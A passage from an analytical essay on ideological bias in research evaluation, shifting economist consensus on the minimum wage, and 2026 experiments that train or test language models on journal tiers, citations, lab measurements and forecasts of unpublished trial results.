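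The dispute neither proves nor rules out an effect of ideology. There were only nine anti-immigration teams, and some participants may have concealed unpopular opinions, as Borjas and Breznau point out. It is also unclear which result supporters and opponents of immigration would prefer. A reader of the online essay comments that some libertarians favour immigration because they hope it will reduce support for welfare.

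Neither side disputes how much the estimates varied. Competent researchers with the same data disagreed about whether support rises or falls, so a conclusion based on one study would have depended heavily on which team did it.

The error in a field's average matters more to a forecaster than the gap between opposing camps. On Borjas and Breznau's figures, the pro-immigration teams' estimates were 0.027 above the moderates' and the anti-immigration teams' were 0.057 below. The average across all 71 teams was only about 0.005 above the moderates' because the anti-immigration teams, though fewer, deviated further and offset most of the pro-immigration teams' deviation. A field without dissenters would have no such offset. Treating the 0.005 as the field's error assumes that the moderates are unbiased, which nobody has shown.

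### Reviewers and identical studies

Experimenters can test more directly for political bias in how researchers judge one another's work by changing a study's conclusion at random. Borjas and Breznau describe an early example, published by Abramowitz and colleagues in 1975. Psychologists reviewed a manuscript on the well-being of student activists who had occupied a campus building. The two versions were identical except that the activists were better off than other students in one and worse off in the other. Left-leaning psychologists gave a higher rating to the version in which the activists were better off.

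In *Ideological biases in research evaluations*, Finseraas, Midtbøen and Thorbjørnsrud (2022) asked Norwegian researchers to rate an invented study of relations between majority and minority groups. Some participants saw a version supporting the theory that contact between groups improves relations, which has a left-liberal leaning, while others saw a version supporting the theory that contact produces conflict. The research design was the same, but participants rated its quality and relevance more highly when the conclusion favoured contact. There was no similar difference on a topic without political significance, which suggests that participants weren't just rewarding a more familiar kind of result.

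These experiments are better evidence of bias than the comparison of 71 teams, because experimenters can randomly assign conclusions but not researchers' politics. However, the experiments measure ratings of invented work, not decisions by journals.

A small difference in acceptance rates could still change which side of a close question appears to have more support. Suppose that 45 per cent of the sound studies on a topic support a favoured conclusion and 55 per cent oppose it. If journals accept half of the supportive studies and 40 per cent of the opposing ones, slightly more than half of the published studies will be supportive. A developer who took the verdict from a count of published studies would get the wrong answer.

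A reviewer might defend the higher ratings by arguing that, if earlier research gives good grounds for believing that contact improves relations, a study that finds the opposite is more likely to contain a mistake and deserves closer scrutiny. This may be sensible for one reviewer, but when every reviewer does it, the published studies partly reflect what reviewers already believed. A reader who treats those studies as independent confirmation then counts the same belief twice.

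Finseraas suggests in *Ideologiske skjevheter* that researchers in a politically uniform field may also feel falsely sure that they have clear answers, dismiss contrary arguments as uninteresting, read ambiguous results in the "right" direction and fail to correct one another in discussion. The last would be the most damaging to forecasts scored against a field's later consensus, since the case for trusting that consensus rests on critics finding the field's mistakes.

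Conventional methods may have an advantage with reviewers too. In the 71-team experiment, participants rated one another's designs from descriptions that omitted results and names. Moderate teams received the highest average score, 0.35 on a standardised scale, against 0.03 for anti-immigration teams and −0.33 for pro-immigration teams. Reviewers may have correctly marked down bad designs, but Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that the highest-rated designs were often conventional ones, which tended to repeat the published finding of no effect, and that an unconventional design could be closer to the truth.

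### Economists and the minimum wage since 1978

A forecaster who predicts a field's later view has to know how that view changes. The minimum wage is a useful case because surveys have covered it for decades. Members of the American Economic Association (AEA) have responded several times to the statement that a minimum wage increases unemployment among young and unskilled workers, choosing whether to agree, agree with provisos or disagree.

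In the 1990 survey round, published in 1992, 79 per cent agreed with or without provisos. The article *Raising the floor* (2020) describes this as close to a consensus for such a quarrelsome profession. In 2000, about 74 per cent agreed, again with or without provisos. For other dates, FEE, a free-market advocacy group, quotes an article by Bloomberg's economics editor, Peter Coy, that cites a 1978 survey of AEA members and two polls by the Kent A. Clark Center.

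| Survey | Claim | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| AEA members, 1978 | Minimum wages substantially reduce employment among low-wage workers (Coy's paraphrase) | 90% |
| AEA members, 1990 | A minimum wage increases unemployment among young and unskilled workers | 79% |
| AEA members, 2000 | The same | 74% |
| Clark Center panel, 2015 | A $15 minimum by 2020 would substantially lower employment | 26% |
| Clark Center panel, 2021 | A $15 minimum would lower employment for low-wage workers in many states | 45% |

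The last column combines different surveys and questions, so it doesn't show a continuous fall from 90 per cent to 26 followed by a partial recovery. The Clark Center surveys a small panel of prominent economists, not the AEA's members. Its 2015 question was about a "substantial" loss of jobs, while its 2021 question was about any loss in many states. An economist who expected modest losses could consistently have said no in 2015 and yes in 2021.

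The verdict also depends on whether agreement with provisos counts as agreement. In 2000, 46 per cent agreed with the AEA statement outright and another 28 per cent agreed with provisos, so a developer who coded the verdict by whether more than half of economists agreed could defend either label.

The latest AEA round ran from December 2020 to April 2021 and repeated the minimum-wage statement among 46 propositions. Geide-Stevenson and La Parra-Perez (2024), in *Consensus among economists 2020*, found more consensus than in earlier decades on many subjects, especially income distribution and the usefulness of fiscal policy. They call a consensus strong when at least two-thirds of respondents take the same side, the answers differ significantly from an even split, and an index of how scattered the answers are is low. In the 2000 round, which Doucouliagos and Stanley cite, only 18 per cent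 of propositions reached a strong consensus. A conference poster by Geide-Stevenson and La Parra-Perez shows that the share was higher in 2020 for each set of repeated questions.

### New evidence, fashion and new members

Economists' later view of a policy is worth predicting when better studies change their minds, but a shift caused by fashion or changes in the group's membership carries no new information about the policy. At first, economists seem to have clearly learned from evidence on the minimum wage. In 1994, David Card and Alan Krueger published a study that found no job losses after a large minimum-wage rise, and agreement with the old view that minimum wages reduce employment later fell.

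The dates don't fit that account very well. The largest recorded drop among AEA members, from 90 to 79 per cent, came before 1994. Agreement fell by only five points between 1990 and 2000, a period that includes the study and the first years of argument about it. *Consensus Among Economists* (Fuller and Geide-Stevenson, 2014) reports 568 replies for the 2011 round. If the 1990 and 2000 rounds had each received that many, a five-point fall would be about two standard errors, just large enough to be statistically significant. The earlier drop may be partly an artefact of a change in wording, if the 1978 wording was as different as Coy's paraphrase suggests.

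Social pressure may have slowed the response. The essay *Why $15 minimum wage is pretty safe* quotes Card as saying that the work "cost me a lot of friends" and that this was one reason he left the subject. If economists are penalized for saying they accept an unwelcome finding, survey answers will lag behind what respondents privately believe. An anonymous questionnaire should be less affected than a signed vote, but the research respondents have read will still come from people who faced the pressure.

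The other propositions offer a rough test for fashion. Some are value judgements, such as the statement that income in the United States should be more equally distributed, which a new estimate of a policy's effect can't settle by itself. So when economists move in the same political direction on value judgements and factual claims, changed values may explain part of the movement on the factual claims. The growing agreement in 2020 on policies to reduce inequality fits this explanation, but it also fits a response to evidence. Economists published a great deal about inequality in those decades, and someone who learns that inequality has risen may want more done about it. Greater faith in fiscal policy is easier to explain by evidence, because the recession that began in 2008 gave economists many new cases to study.

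Changes in membership are even harder to separate from changes of mind, because each round goes to whoever belongs to the association at the time rather than to the same people. If a quarter of the members in 2000 had joined since 1990, and 59 per cent of those newcomers agreed, agreement could have fallen from 79 to 74 per cent without a single economist changing their mind. Differences in who replies could have a similar effect. In the latest round, 1,770 of the roughly 8,100 economists who received the questionnaire answered it.

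Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said*, studied whether economists' views of a statement depend on who supposedly made it. They found that the results varied by gender, country, research area and undergraduate major, in patterns they consider consistent with ideological bias. The average opinion in economics can therefore change as more women or more foreign-trained economists join the profession. If the newcomers are better informed than the people they replace, this change can bring the field closer to the truth.

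The surveys can therefore show when an opinion shifted and which other opinions shifted with it, but not how much of the shift came from evidence, fashion or changes in membership. Measuring that would require interviewing the same economists repeatedly and asking which studies they had read. Geide-Stevenson and La Parra-Perez list the links between changes in consensus and findings in the literature as a subject for their future work.

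Economists' views on the minimum wage probably became more accurate over the long run. Gechert and colleagues' corrected estimate of the employment effect was close to zero, so most AEA members in 1978 and 1990 seem to have been too pessimistic about ordinary increases. A model that had learned to predict the 1990 consensus would have made the same error, and its developer would not have discovered it for a long time.

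Opinion may now be moving again. *The 30-Year Debate Over the Minimum Wage Is Still Not Settled* (Jayakumar, 2026) collects press coverage, including an *Economist* headline from November 2025 about economists getting "cold feet" over high minimum wages. Such a shift wouldn't necessarily be a return to the view of 1978, because an economist can think that small increases don't reduce employment but very large ones do.

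Economists also disagree about what existing research on the minimum wage has found. Neumark and Shirley (2021), in *Myth or Measurement*, call it puzzling that published summaries of the American evidence contradict one another. So even a forecaster who knew the results of every future study would have to guess how reviewers would describe them.

### Predicting results before they are known

Surveys record what economists believe about policies whose effects remain in dispute. But to find out how accurate researchers are, and in which direction they err, someone has to ask them to predict results that will soon be known. The Social Science Prediction Platform lets researchers post a study and collect predictions of its findings. Past projects have covered cash payments to households in Chicago and a scheme that informs workers about attractive occupations.

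*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyses all 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024, for which more than 4,700 people made 53,298 forecasts. Results were available for 66 of the projects. Because people forecast a particular study in advance, journals have little opportunity to select which forecasts are scored, though the 34 projects without results may differ from the rest.

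On average, the forecasters expected larger effects than the studies found, but the average forecast was still a fairly good guide to the actual effect. Projects with higher forecasts tended to have larger effects. Lewis and colleagues found the same pattern in meta-analyses in psychology.

Forecasters could have learned this optimism from an inflated literature, or they may just be hopeful about interventions. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) offers some support for the first explanation. The behavioural scientists overestimated both the effects of interventions and how often published psychology findings would replicate. Simple heuristics and models did at least as well, and often better. Someone who trusts published findings too much will tend to forecast effects that are too large, even if they aren't enthusiastic about the policy.

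Academics were only slightly more accurate than non-academics in DellaVigna and Vivalt's data, and people who worked in the field of the study did no better than other forecasters. In the two tournaments reported in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, teams of social scientists forecast how trends in society would develop over the following months. They were on average no more accurate than simple statistical models or the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public, but scientists with expertise in the subject did better than other scientists. Subject expertise may have helped only in the tournaments because knowing a subject's recent history is useful for extending a trend, but may be less useful for judging what a new programme will add.

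In forecasts of experiments, more confident forecasters were less accurate. This raises a doubt about the Clark Center's confidence-weighted results, which it reports alongside its panel of economists' unweighted votes. The pattern may not carry over to economists' votes on policy, but a developer who planned to use the weighted votes as labels would have good reason to check the unweighted ones too.

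Accuracy persisted from one study to the next, so DellaVigna and Vivalt could identify a group of unusually good forecasters. In a revised version, they improve the average forecast by giving more weight to people with good records and shrinking the average towards a realistic size. In the simplest form of shrinkage, if past forecasts averaged six percentage points and past results averaged three, a new forecast of eight would become four. The method needs a good number of finished studies to estimate this ratio. It also corrects forecasts only towards what those studies report, so it doesn't remove errors the studies share, such as missed displacement.

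## Experiments that train language models on a field's record

Databases hold millions of decisions by journals about which papers to accept and by researchers about which to cite. A developer can use these records to train a model on a field's judgement without surveying researchers or waiting for a meta-analysis. Three 2026 projects used such records to train or grade language models. A fourth took most of its labels from laboratory measurements, which makes it a useful comparison.

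### Predicting where an idea was published

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) sorted the journals of eight social sciences into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited". They used a language model to condense each article into a pitch of 120 to 150 words that gives the research question, the theory and the claimed contribution, but not the authors' names or the journal. One pitch, for example, is about whether mentioning video-game skills on a CV affects how employers rate an applicant. They then trained a model to predict, from the pitch, the tier of the journal that published the article.

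Gong and colleagues fine-tuned small models, training them further on 2,094 to 5,593 pitches per field, and tested them on articles published after June 2025. The best model in each field was right from 55.0 per cent of the time in public administration to 85.5 per cent in psychology, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

In management, 48 journal editors and editorial board members also rated the pitches. Their majority vote matched the journal's tier for 41.6 per cent of the 89 pitches without a tied vote, while the best fine-tuned model was right on 59.2 per cent of all 120. But Gong and colleagues asked the editors to rate the quality of each idea, then scored those ratings against the journal's tier. An editor who thinks leading journals overrate a certain kind of work would be marked down for rating it low. Each pitch also had only about three expert ratings. The models predict the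 journals' decisions better than a handful of editors do, but they may not be better judges of ideas.

General-purpose models averaged only about 32 per cent across the fields. Much of the error came from misjudging the boundaries between tiers, since several models put most pitches into one or two tiers. GPT-4.1 could predict journals' preferences fairly well even before fine-tuning. When asked which of two management pitches came from the higher tier, it was right 76.0 per cent of the time, and fine-tuning raised this to 84.3 per cent.

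The models probably learned, in part, which topics belong to which journals. In the psychology list, the *Journal of Happiness Studies* is in the "fair" tier and *Psychology of Religion and Spirituality* is in the "limited" one, so a pitch about happiness or religion is a strong clue to its tier. An untrained model hasn't seen which topics go with which tier in this list, so it could miss such clues even if they reveal the tier. Gong and colleagues argue instead that untrained models would do better than chance if surface cues revealed the tier. Models trained on management scored only 32 to 38 per cent in the other seven fields, which suggests that most of what they had learned was specific to management.

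For a minister, the more serious limitation is that the pitches are supposed to leave out a study's results, though the one about video games hints at them. Two trials of the same training programme, one finding a large gain in employment and the other none, could have nearly identical pitches. A model that reads only the pitch would have to give both the same answer, so the minister can't learn much from its forecast about whether the programme works.

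### Confidence about the tier

The fine-tuned models were more confident when they were right. The most confident tenth of their predictions averaged 94.6 per cent accuracy across the eight fields. Gong and colleagues suggest that journals could use the models' confidence to sort submissions, sending those with low-confidence predictions to human reviewers.

The confidence refers to the journal's tier. If a well-calibrated model gives "exceptional" a probability of 90 per cent, nine in ten such pitches came from exceptional journals, even if half of the articles' findings were false. As with verdicts, comparing the forecasts with the labels can't expose a bias that the labels contain.

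A model can be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong and still be poorly calibrated. The management model that scored 59.2 per cent had the worst calibration of all the fine-tuned models, as its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points. Another model was right on 57.5 per cent of the same pitches, with an average gap of about 10 points. An editor who plans to rely on the stated confidence should choose the second model, even though it is slightly less accurate.

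Gong and colleagues treat the tier as "an institutional proxy for field-level evaluation, not as ground-truth quality", and warn that models may inherit journals' preference for incremental work and dominant paradigms. They argue that it is still worth using because individual reviewers barely agree with one another, whereas a field's accumulated decisions sort papers fairly consistently. A model trained on thousands of decisions can therefore learn something that no single reviewer could tell it. But as with pooled studies, combining many decisions cancels out only the quirks that reviewers don't share.

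The proxy also changes over time. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 was right on 46.7 per cent of the recent pitches, compared with 58.3 per cent for the same model trained on newer articles. The model trained on older articles also predicted "exceptional" about 1.5 times as often as it should have. Gong and colleagues attribute this to rising standards as journals received more submissions. Whatever the cause, an idea that would have counted as exceptional in 2018 may not now, even if the world it describes has not changed.

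### From predicting citations to proposing research

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses citations to train a model, then uses that model to direct new research. The first stage trains a judge on 720,341 pairs of papers drawn from 2.1 million preprints. Both papers in a pair come from the same field and period, but one has clearly more citations. The judge reads both titles and abstracts, reasons in writing and picks one paper. It receives a reward of 1 if it picks the more cited paper and 0 otherwise.

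Training raised the accuracy of the larger of the two main judges, which has 30 billion parameters, from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent on new pairs. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, because the judge must pick the right paper in both orders of presentation. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6 per cent without this training, so large models evidently learn a good deal about what gets cited from their ordinary training.

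The label records how much other researchers used a paper, or at least mentioned it. Gong and colleagues object that citations take years to accumulate and depend partly on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections. Tong and colleagues partly answered this objection by comparing papers linked to the same researcher and papers on very similar topics. The judge still outperformed its untrained version in both comparisons.

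The judge also predicted which of two papers had the higher peer-review scores at a machine-learning conference (88.5 per cent accuracy) and which attracted more attention online (86.3 per cent). Tong and colleagues take this as evidence that it has learned something general about scientific value. It might have, but citations, review scores and online attention don't depend on whether a paper's findings held up. A judge that had learned to recognise popular papers would pass the same tests, since reviewers, readers and citing authors can all be drawn to the same things.

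In the second stage, another model, here called the proposer, reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes several ideas for follow-up research. A smaller judge, with 4 billion parameters and an accuracy of 77.3 per cent, compares every idea with every other. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins, so one that wins two of three gets two-thirds. Training then makes the proposer more likely to write ideas like the winners.

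Three general-purpose language models compared the trained proposer's ideas with those of the same model before training, and by majority vote chose the new ones 81.5 per cent of the time. When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that had not been trained on citations, the figure was 73.0 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from training against any language-model judge, and training the judge on citations added about eight points. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the proposed research, so the result shows only which ideas language models rate as likely to have more impact.

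### How a small preference for fashion grows

Fashion can bias this system before the proposer writes anything. Papers on a topic that many people are about to take up will collect citations whether or not they are good, and matching by field, date and topic removes only part of this effect, as Tong and colleagues concede. The proposer also starts from highly cited papers, so every idea builds on something already popular. The language models that grade the finished ideas may well favor the same ideas as the judge, in which case their grades wouldn't reveal a problem.

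Training on this reward then magnifies the judge's preference. Suppose that half of a proposer's ideas are on a fashionable topic and are no better or worse than the rest. The judge picks the fashionable idea in 60 per cent of comparisons with an unfashionable one, and picks at random between two ideas of the same kind. Against a rival drawn at random, a fashionable idea wins 55 per cent of the time and an unfashionable one 45 per cent. If each round of training changes the share of each kind in proportion to its win rate, the fashionable share grows as follows.

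| Rounds of training | Share of ideas on the fashionable topic |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 74% |
| 10 | 89% |

The fashionable topic's share keeps growing even after the topic is common, because a fashionable idea always has a win rate ten points higher than an unfashionable one facing the same rivals. A judge with this bias gets only some close comparisons wrong, but a proposer trained on its rewards ends up writing about the fashionable topic almost every time.

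The invented case leaves out two things that could limit a shift towards fashionable topics. The training method penalises a proposer for moving too far from its starting point, and a clearly better idea on an unfashionable topic can still win. A developer could check how much these limit the shift in practice by counting the proposals on each topic before and after training.

Testing the judge more carefully on citations wouldn't reveal its bias toward fashionable papers. If those papers really are cited more, the bias makes the judge better at predicting citations, and a developer who selects the most accurate judge may be selecting the most biased one. By 2021, nudge trials in academic journals had found average effects about six times as large as those in trials by government nudge units. A judge trained on behavioural science citations at that time would presumably have favoured proposals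 for more nudges.

The same thing could happen more slowly through journals. Gong and colleagues recommend retraining their models periodically on current publications. If journals also used the models to fast-track some submissions and reject others, each new model would learn from decisions that the previous one had influenced, and a preference could persist after the editors who first held it had left.

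### Proposals that resemble later papers

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, judge research proposals by whether researchers later did something similar, rather than by citations or journal rank. A language model writes a proposal from a research question and up to five earlier papers. A search finds the ten most similar papers published after a cutoff date at three large machine-learning conferences. Another language model rates how closely each matches the proposal, and the highest rating becomes the proposal's score.

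Wang and colleagues used the score only to grade proposals. For training, they had a language model turn 2024 papers into the proposals their authors might have written beforehand, then fine-tuned models to imitate those proposals. The largest model's score on questions drawn from 2025 papers rose from 63.0 to 69.7 out of 100. Both the training examples and the score are based on papers the conferences accepted, so neither covers directions that nobody pursued or that reviewers rejected.

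Taking the best match also favours crowded areas. If each later paper in an area has an independent 10 per cent chance of closely matching a given proposal, the chance of at least one close match is 65 per cent in an area with ten papers and 19 per cent in an area with two. Wang and colleagues state that the score "rewards mainstream or incremental research directions" and can be unfair to a strong, original proposal that nobody took up. In labour economics, a proposal to count the jobseekers whom trainees displace would score poorly as long as most trials didn't count them.

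Unlike Tong and colleagues, they tried some of the ideas. A coding agent carried out two high-scoring proposals with a little human help, and one of them, a new way of prompting a model to choose between reasoning strategies, improved accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 4.17 per cent. This tested the ideas against results rather than opinion, but with only two proposals and no low-scoring ones for comparison, it can't show whether a higher score makes an idea more likely to work. In a separate comparison, graduate students with reviewing experience liked the model's proposals about as much as ones derived from published papers, with 25 wins, 25 losses and 10 ties.

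### Labels from laboratory measurements

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, built a benchmark called EDB-Bio, in which most of the labels come from instruments. A typical question is whether a drug raises the activity of a particular gene in a particular line of cancer cells. The model receives the results of up to 16 other experiments, some closely related and some irrelevant, and outputs a probability. The correct answer comes from a measurement the developers held back.

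The 96,000 training questions are divided equally between three domains. The drug questions come from an atlas that reports a result for each combination of drug, cell line and gene, and only about 9 per cent of these results are significant. The atlas includes results regardless of whether journal editors would find them interesting. In that respect it resembles the nudge units' complete record of 126 trials, which is rare in policy research. The questions on gene dependency, which cover the genes that cancer cells need to grow, also draw on systematic laboratory screens.

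Half of the claims in the benchmark are true, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent has a Brier score of 0.25. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol did not score significantly better than that, although both tended to rank true claims above false ones. Igoe and colleagues then trained three versions of an open model. The best was trained with cross-entropy, which is a proper scoring rule like the Brier score, and it scored 0.177. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would get the same score by giving every claim either 77 or 23 per cent. The other two versions, rewarded on the Brier score, were better calibrated. The average gap between their stated probabilities and the observed frequencies was 0.032, compared with 0.066 for the cross-entropy version.

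These models have learned to predict results instead of reputations, but their probabilities still depend on how the developers constructed the questions. A "no" usually means that the held-out experiment was inconclusive, and only sometimes that it found the opposite, so a real but small effect can count as false. The even split between true and false claims is also artificial. If only one claim in ten were true, which is closer to the rate in the drug atlas, a claim with a 77 per cent chance of being true in the benchmark would have about a 27 per cent chance. Some of the general-purpose models' apparent underconfidence may be reasonable, because most drugs don't affect most genes.

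The third domain is closer to a field's record, because its labels come from a catalogue of published associations between genetic variants and traits such as diseases. A claim counts as true if the association goes in the stated direction and has a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸. A single test of a non-existent association would meet that threshold by chance about once in 20 million times, so false positives are less of a worry here than in most of economics. But the catalogue contains few negatives, and an association that researchers tested and never reported can't appear as a label.

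Another weakness of this domain is that, for 53.2 per cent of its test questions, the held-out result had appeared as evidence in another question used for training or for choosing between versions of the model. Removing all such questions changed the trained models' average Brier scores across the three domains by at most 0.005, so memorisation seems to explain little of their success. The other two domains are still cleaner examples of training on measurement, with overlaps of 0.6 and 10.1 per cent.

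Igoe and colleagues also used a trained model to choose research. For each possible experiment, the system estimates how much the result would reduce the model's uncertainty about a claim, and it picks the experiment with the largest expected reduction. The first experiment chosen this way yielded about 2.5 times as much information as the one chosen by the best general-purpose model. But "information" was defined by the trained model's own uncertainty, so the method was partly evaluating itself. When Igoe and colleagues instead measured how quickly belief moved towards the measured answer, the advantage over Claude Opus 5 was slight. A proposer rewarded by a citation judge has no measured answer to serve as a similar check.

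### A test with findings that failed to replicate

None of the four papers tests whether training on a field's record makes a model favour popular findings that later failed to replicate. Such a test would take fairly little work, since replication projects in psychology and the social sciences have already produced replication results for many findings.

A developer could pair findings from the same field and year, one that replicated and one that didn't, and ask the model which is more likely to replicate. The question should be explicitly about replication, because a model asked about citations can't be faulted for predicting them. As with the test of a probe for truth, the most informative pairs are those in which the more cited finding failed to replicate, because popularity and truth then favor different answers.

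The crucial comparison is between the same model before and after training on citations. Suppose the model picks the replicated finding in 55 of 100 conflicting pairs before training and in 35 afterwards. Training would then have changed its answers about what is true as well as what is popular. If the number stayed near 55, the model would have learned to forecast citations without making its other judgements worse, which is the desired result for a consensus forecaster that can also be asked about effects.

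The replications would have to be more recent than the model's training data, or the model might have memorized which findings failed. The pitches used with models trained on journal tiers leave out results, so the developer would also have to add a sentence stating what each study found. To test a proposer, the developer could give it findings that later failed to replicate as starting points and count how often it suggests repeating the original experiment before building on the finding.

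## Tests of language models on policy effects

Replications would show whether a model rates true findings above popular ones, but few policy studies have been replicated. Researchers have built larger tests by comparing models' forecasts with either the results of trials that were unpublished when the model's training data ended, or the sign (positive or negative) that a journal article reports for an effect. Both contain chance error, but the journal signs also depend on which results authors, referees and editors selected, so a model that correctly predicts the true effect can be marked wrong.

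### Forecasting trials before their results are public

Economists often register a trial by posting a plan online before they have results. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) used such plans to test six models. Claude Opus 5 read each plan and wrote questions about the effects the trial would measure, and GPT-6 Astra checked the questions. Neither had access to the finished paper. The six models then read the plan, without web access, and gave a mean forecast and a range. Vivalt scored each model only on papers that first appeared after its knowledge cutoff. The full sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers released in 2026, on subjects from phone bans in schools to online "buddies" for jobseekers.

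GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, was eligible for 862 questions from the 21 papers released since May. Its median absolute error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the mean effect in the other papers. Its mean squared error, which gives more weight to large misses, was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for predicting the other papers' mean and 0.040 for always predicting zero.

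An error of 0.053 standard deviations would still matter to the minister. If 13 per cent of untrained jobseekers find work, one standard deviation of employment is about 34 percentage points, so the error is about 1.8 points, nearly as large as the two-point gain she is asking about. But some of the error comes from sampling noise in the trials. If a trial has 1,000 people per group and a standard error of 1.5 points, even a forecaster who knew the exact effect would have a median error of about one point when compared with the trial's result.

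Vivalt has a correction for this. If *f* is the forecast, θ the effect and SE the trial's standard error, the expected squared error against the trial's estimate is

(f − θ)² + SE².

Subtracting SE² leaves the squared error against the effect. For the 19 recent papers with usable standard errors, this lowers Astra's score from 0.024 to 0.015. The correction removes chance error, but not any bias the trials share.

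Vivalt also tested how well meta-analyses would have done, using an older dataset that covers 47 combinations of a development programme and an outcome, such as cash transfers and school enrolment. Predicting each study from a meta-analysis of the others gave a median error of 0.093. Vivalt cautions that the samples differ. The older effects were larger, which made large errors more likely. After Vivalt rescaled them to the size of the recent ones, the meta-analyses' mean squared error fell from 0.095 to 0.035. Astra's was still lower, at 0.021, but the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12). Astra may well forecast better than a meta-analysis, but nobody has compared the two on the same trials.

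The forecasts were only slightly too spread out. When Astra's forecast was higher by 0.10, the result was higher by about 0.086 on average. Five of the six models gave 80 per cent ranges that contained between 75 and 83 per cent of the results. These figures aren't comparable with the answers that Gechert and colleagues got from GPT-4, which summarised conventional wisdom rather than forecasting a particular study's result.

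A model could also score well because it had already seen the results. Vivalt excluded papers whose findings had leaked early, for instance through a seminar abstract, and then removed the best-forecast papers one by one, up to about half the sample. The models still beat the other papers' mean. A few papers' plans reported pilot findings, which are legitimate but unusually helpful clues. Without those papers, Astra's mean squared error was 0.023, compared with 0.038 for the other papers' mean.

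### Simulating the people in the trial

A model can also forecast an experiment by simulating its participants. For *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They told GPT-4 to answer as various Americans would after reading each version of the experimental material, and used the difference between the simulated answers in two conditions as the predicted effect.

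These predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not public at the model's training cutoff. It was lower for 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which test many interventions at once, but was still comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts.

GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of effects. In a commentary on the work, the economist Steve Bickley puts the predicted effects at around twice the real ones. A government could use such a model to choose the more persuasive of two letters, but if the model predicted a three-point gain, the real gain would probably be about 1.5 points, below the minister's threshold. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in foreign-policy experiments on groups. Simulated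 and human effects had the same direction in five of six comparisons, but the simulated effects could be the wrong size.

GPT-4 may have learned its exaggeration from the literature, since published effects in economics are also typically twice as large as they should be, but simulation can exaggerate effects by itself. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) found in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* that simulated participants often give nearly identical answers. This lack of spread inflates any effect measured in standard deviations. At settings that allowed little randomness, 12 simulated effects exceeded four standard deviations, while no human effect in the project they used for comparison exceeded two.

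What people say in surveys also differs from what they do. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on two field experiments on COVID-19 vaccination, in Ghana and Sweden, where official records showed who got vaccinated. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the 60 per cent of participants held back for testing. Four open models trained on related trials and surveys predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

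Batistoni and colleagues then trained the models on data from a pilot sample, a fifth of the trial's participants. The predicted vaccination rates became realistic, but the predicted effects mostly copied the pilot's. The payment appeared to add 1.6 points in the Swedish pilot, and models trained on the pilot alone predicted between 1.6 and 2.8. Across all five Swedish interventions, their typical errors were 2.3 to 3.0 points, no better than the 2.3 points from predicting no effect. Sampling error in the test data alone could produce an error of up to 3.5 points, so even a good model's errors might not have been noticeably smaller.

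The Brier score, which is lower for better forecasts, helps to explain why models learn so little about effects from training on individual outcomes. A model that ignores a five-point effect misstates each treated person's probability by about 0.05, which raises its score by 0.05², or 0.0025. Batistoni and colleagues put the increase at about 0.002. A model can lower its score far more by learning which people were going to get vaccinated anyway. In Sweden, the pilot-trained models did this using questions about attitudes to vaccination. They reduced squared error by 15 to 17 per cent but still missed the payment's effect.

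Without extra training, GPT-4o predicted 4.2 points for the Swedish payment, matching the published estimate rather than the 4.7 points in the held-out sample. The trial was public before GPT-4o's training ended, so the model may have memorized the article. One match is weak evidence of that, but it shows why Vivalt's insistence on unreleased results matters, since a model that has memorized published results will score well when tested on them.

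### Replications as the answer

Ashokkumar and colleagues also explored using a model's predictions to choose which findings most need replicating. Saynova and colleagues tested a version of this idea on 14 psychology findings, nine of which had replicated. They counted a finding as likely to replicate if the simulated participants showed a significant effect in the original direction.

Among the results that covered most of the findings, the best came from Mistral 7B, a small open model. It gave usable answers for 11 findings and classified eight correctly. Seven of the 11 had replicated, so always answering "replicates" would have got seven right. On the F1 score, the measure Saynova and colleagues chose, always answering "replicates" would have scored 0.78, and Mistral scored 0.77. The models are old and the sample is tiny, so the test is weak evidence about current models.

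Three other AI systems come closer to the consensus forecaster, because their developers built them to predict what experts would say about a finding's replicability. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* reports that the systems matched the distribution of expert judgements modestly well but failed to distinguish findings that replicated from those that didn't. Developers risk this kind of failure when they train on opinion. It could have come from errors in the experts' judgements or from systems that predicted those judgements poorly, and each would need a different remedy.

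The Center for Open Science (COS) has since run a contest in which teams submit automated forecasts of replications. COS's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* reports better discrimination than in the first round, but the teams' forecasts still gave too high a chance of success to claims that failed to replicate. In the third round, the teams knew how often earlier claims had replicated. *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* suggests that this may have anchored their forecasts to a rate about ten points too high for the new claims, which came from a different project. The round had only 41 new claims, too few for a firm conclusion about calibration.

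### What a trial result leaves out

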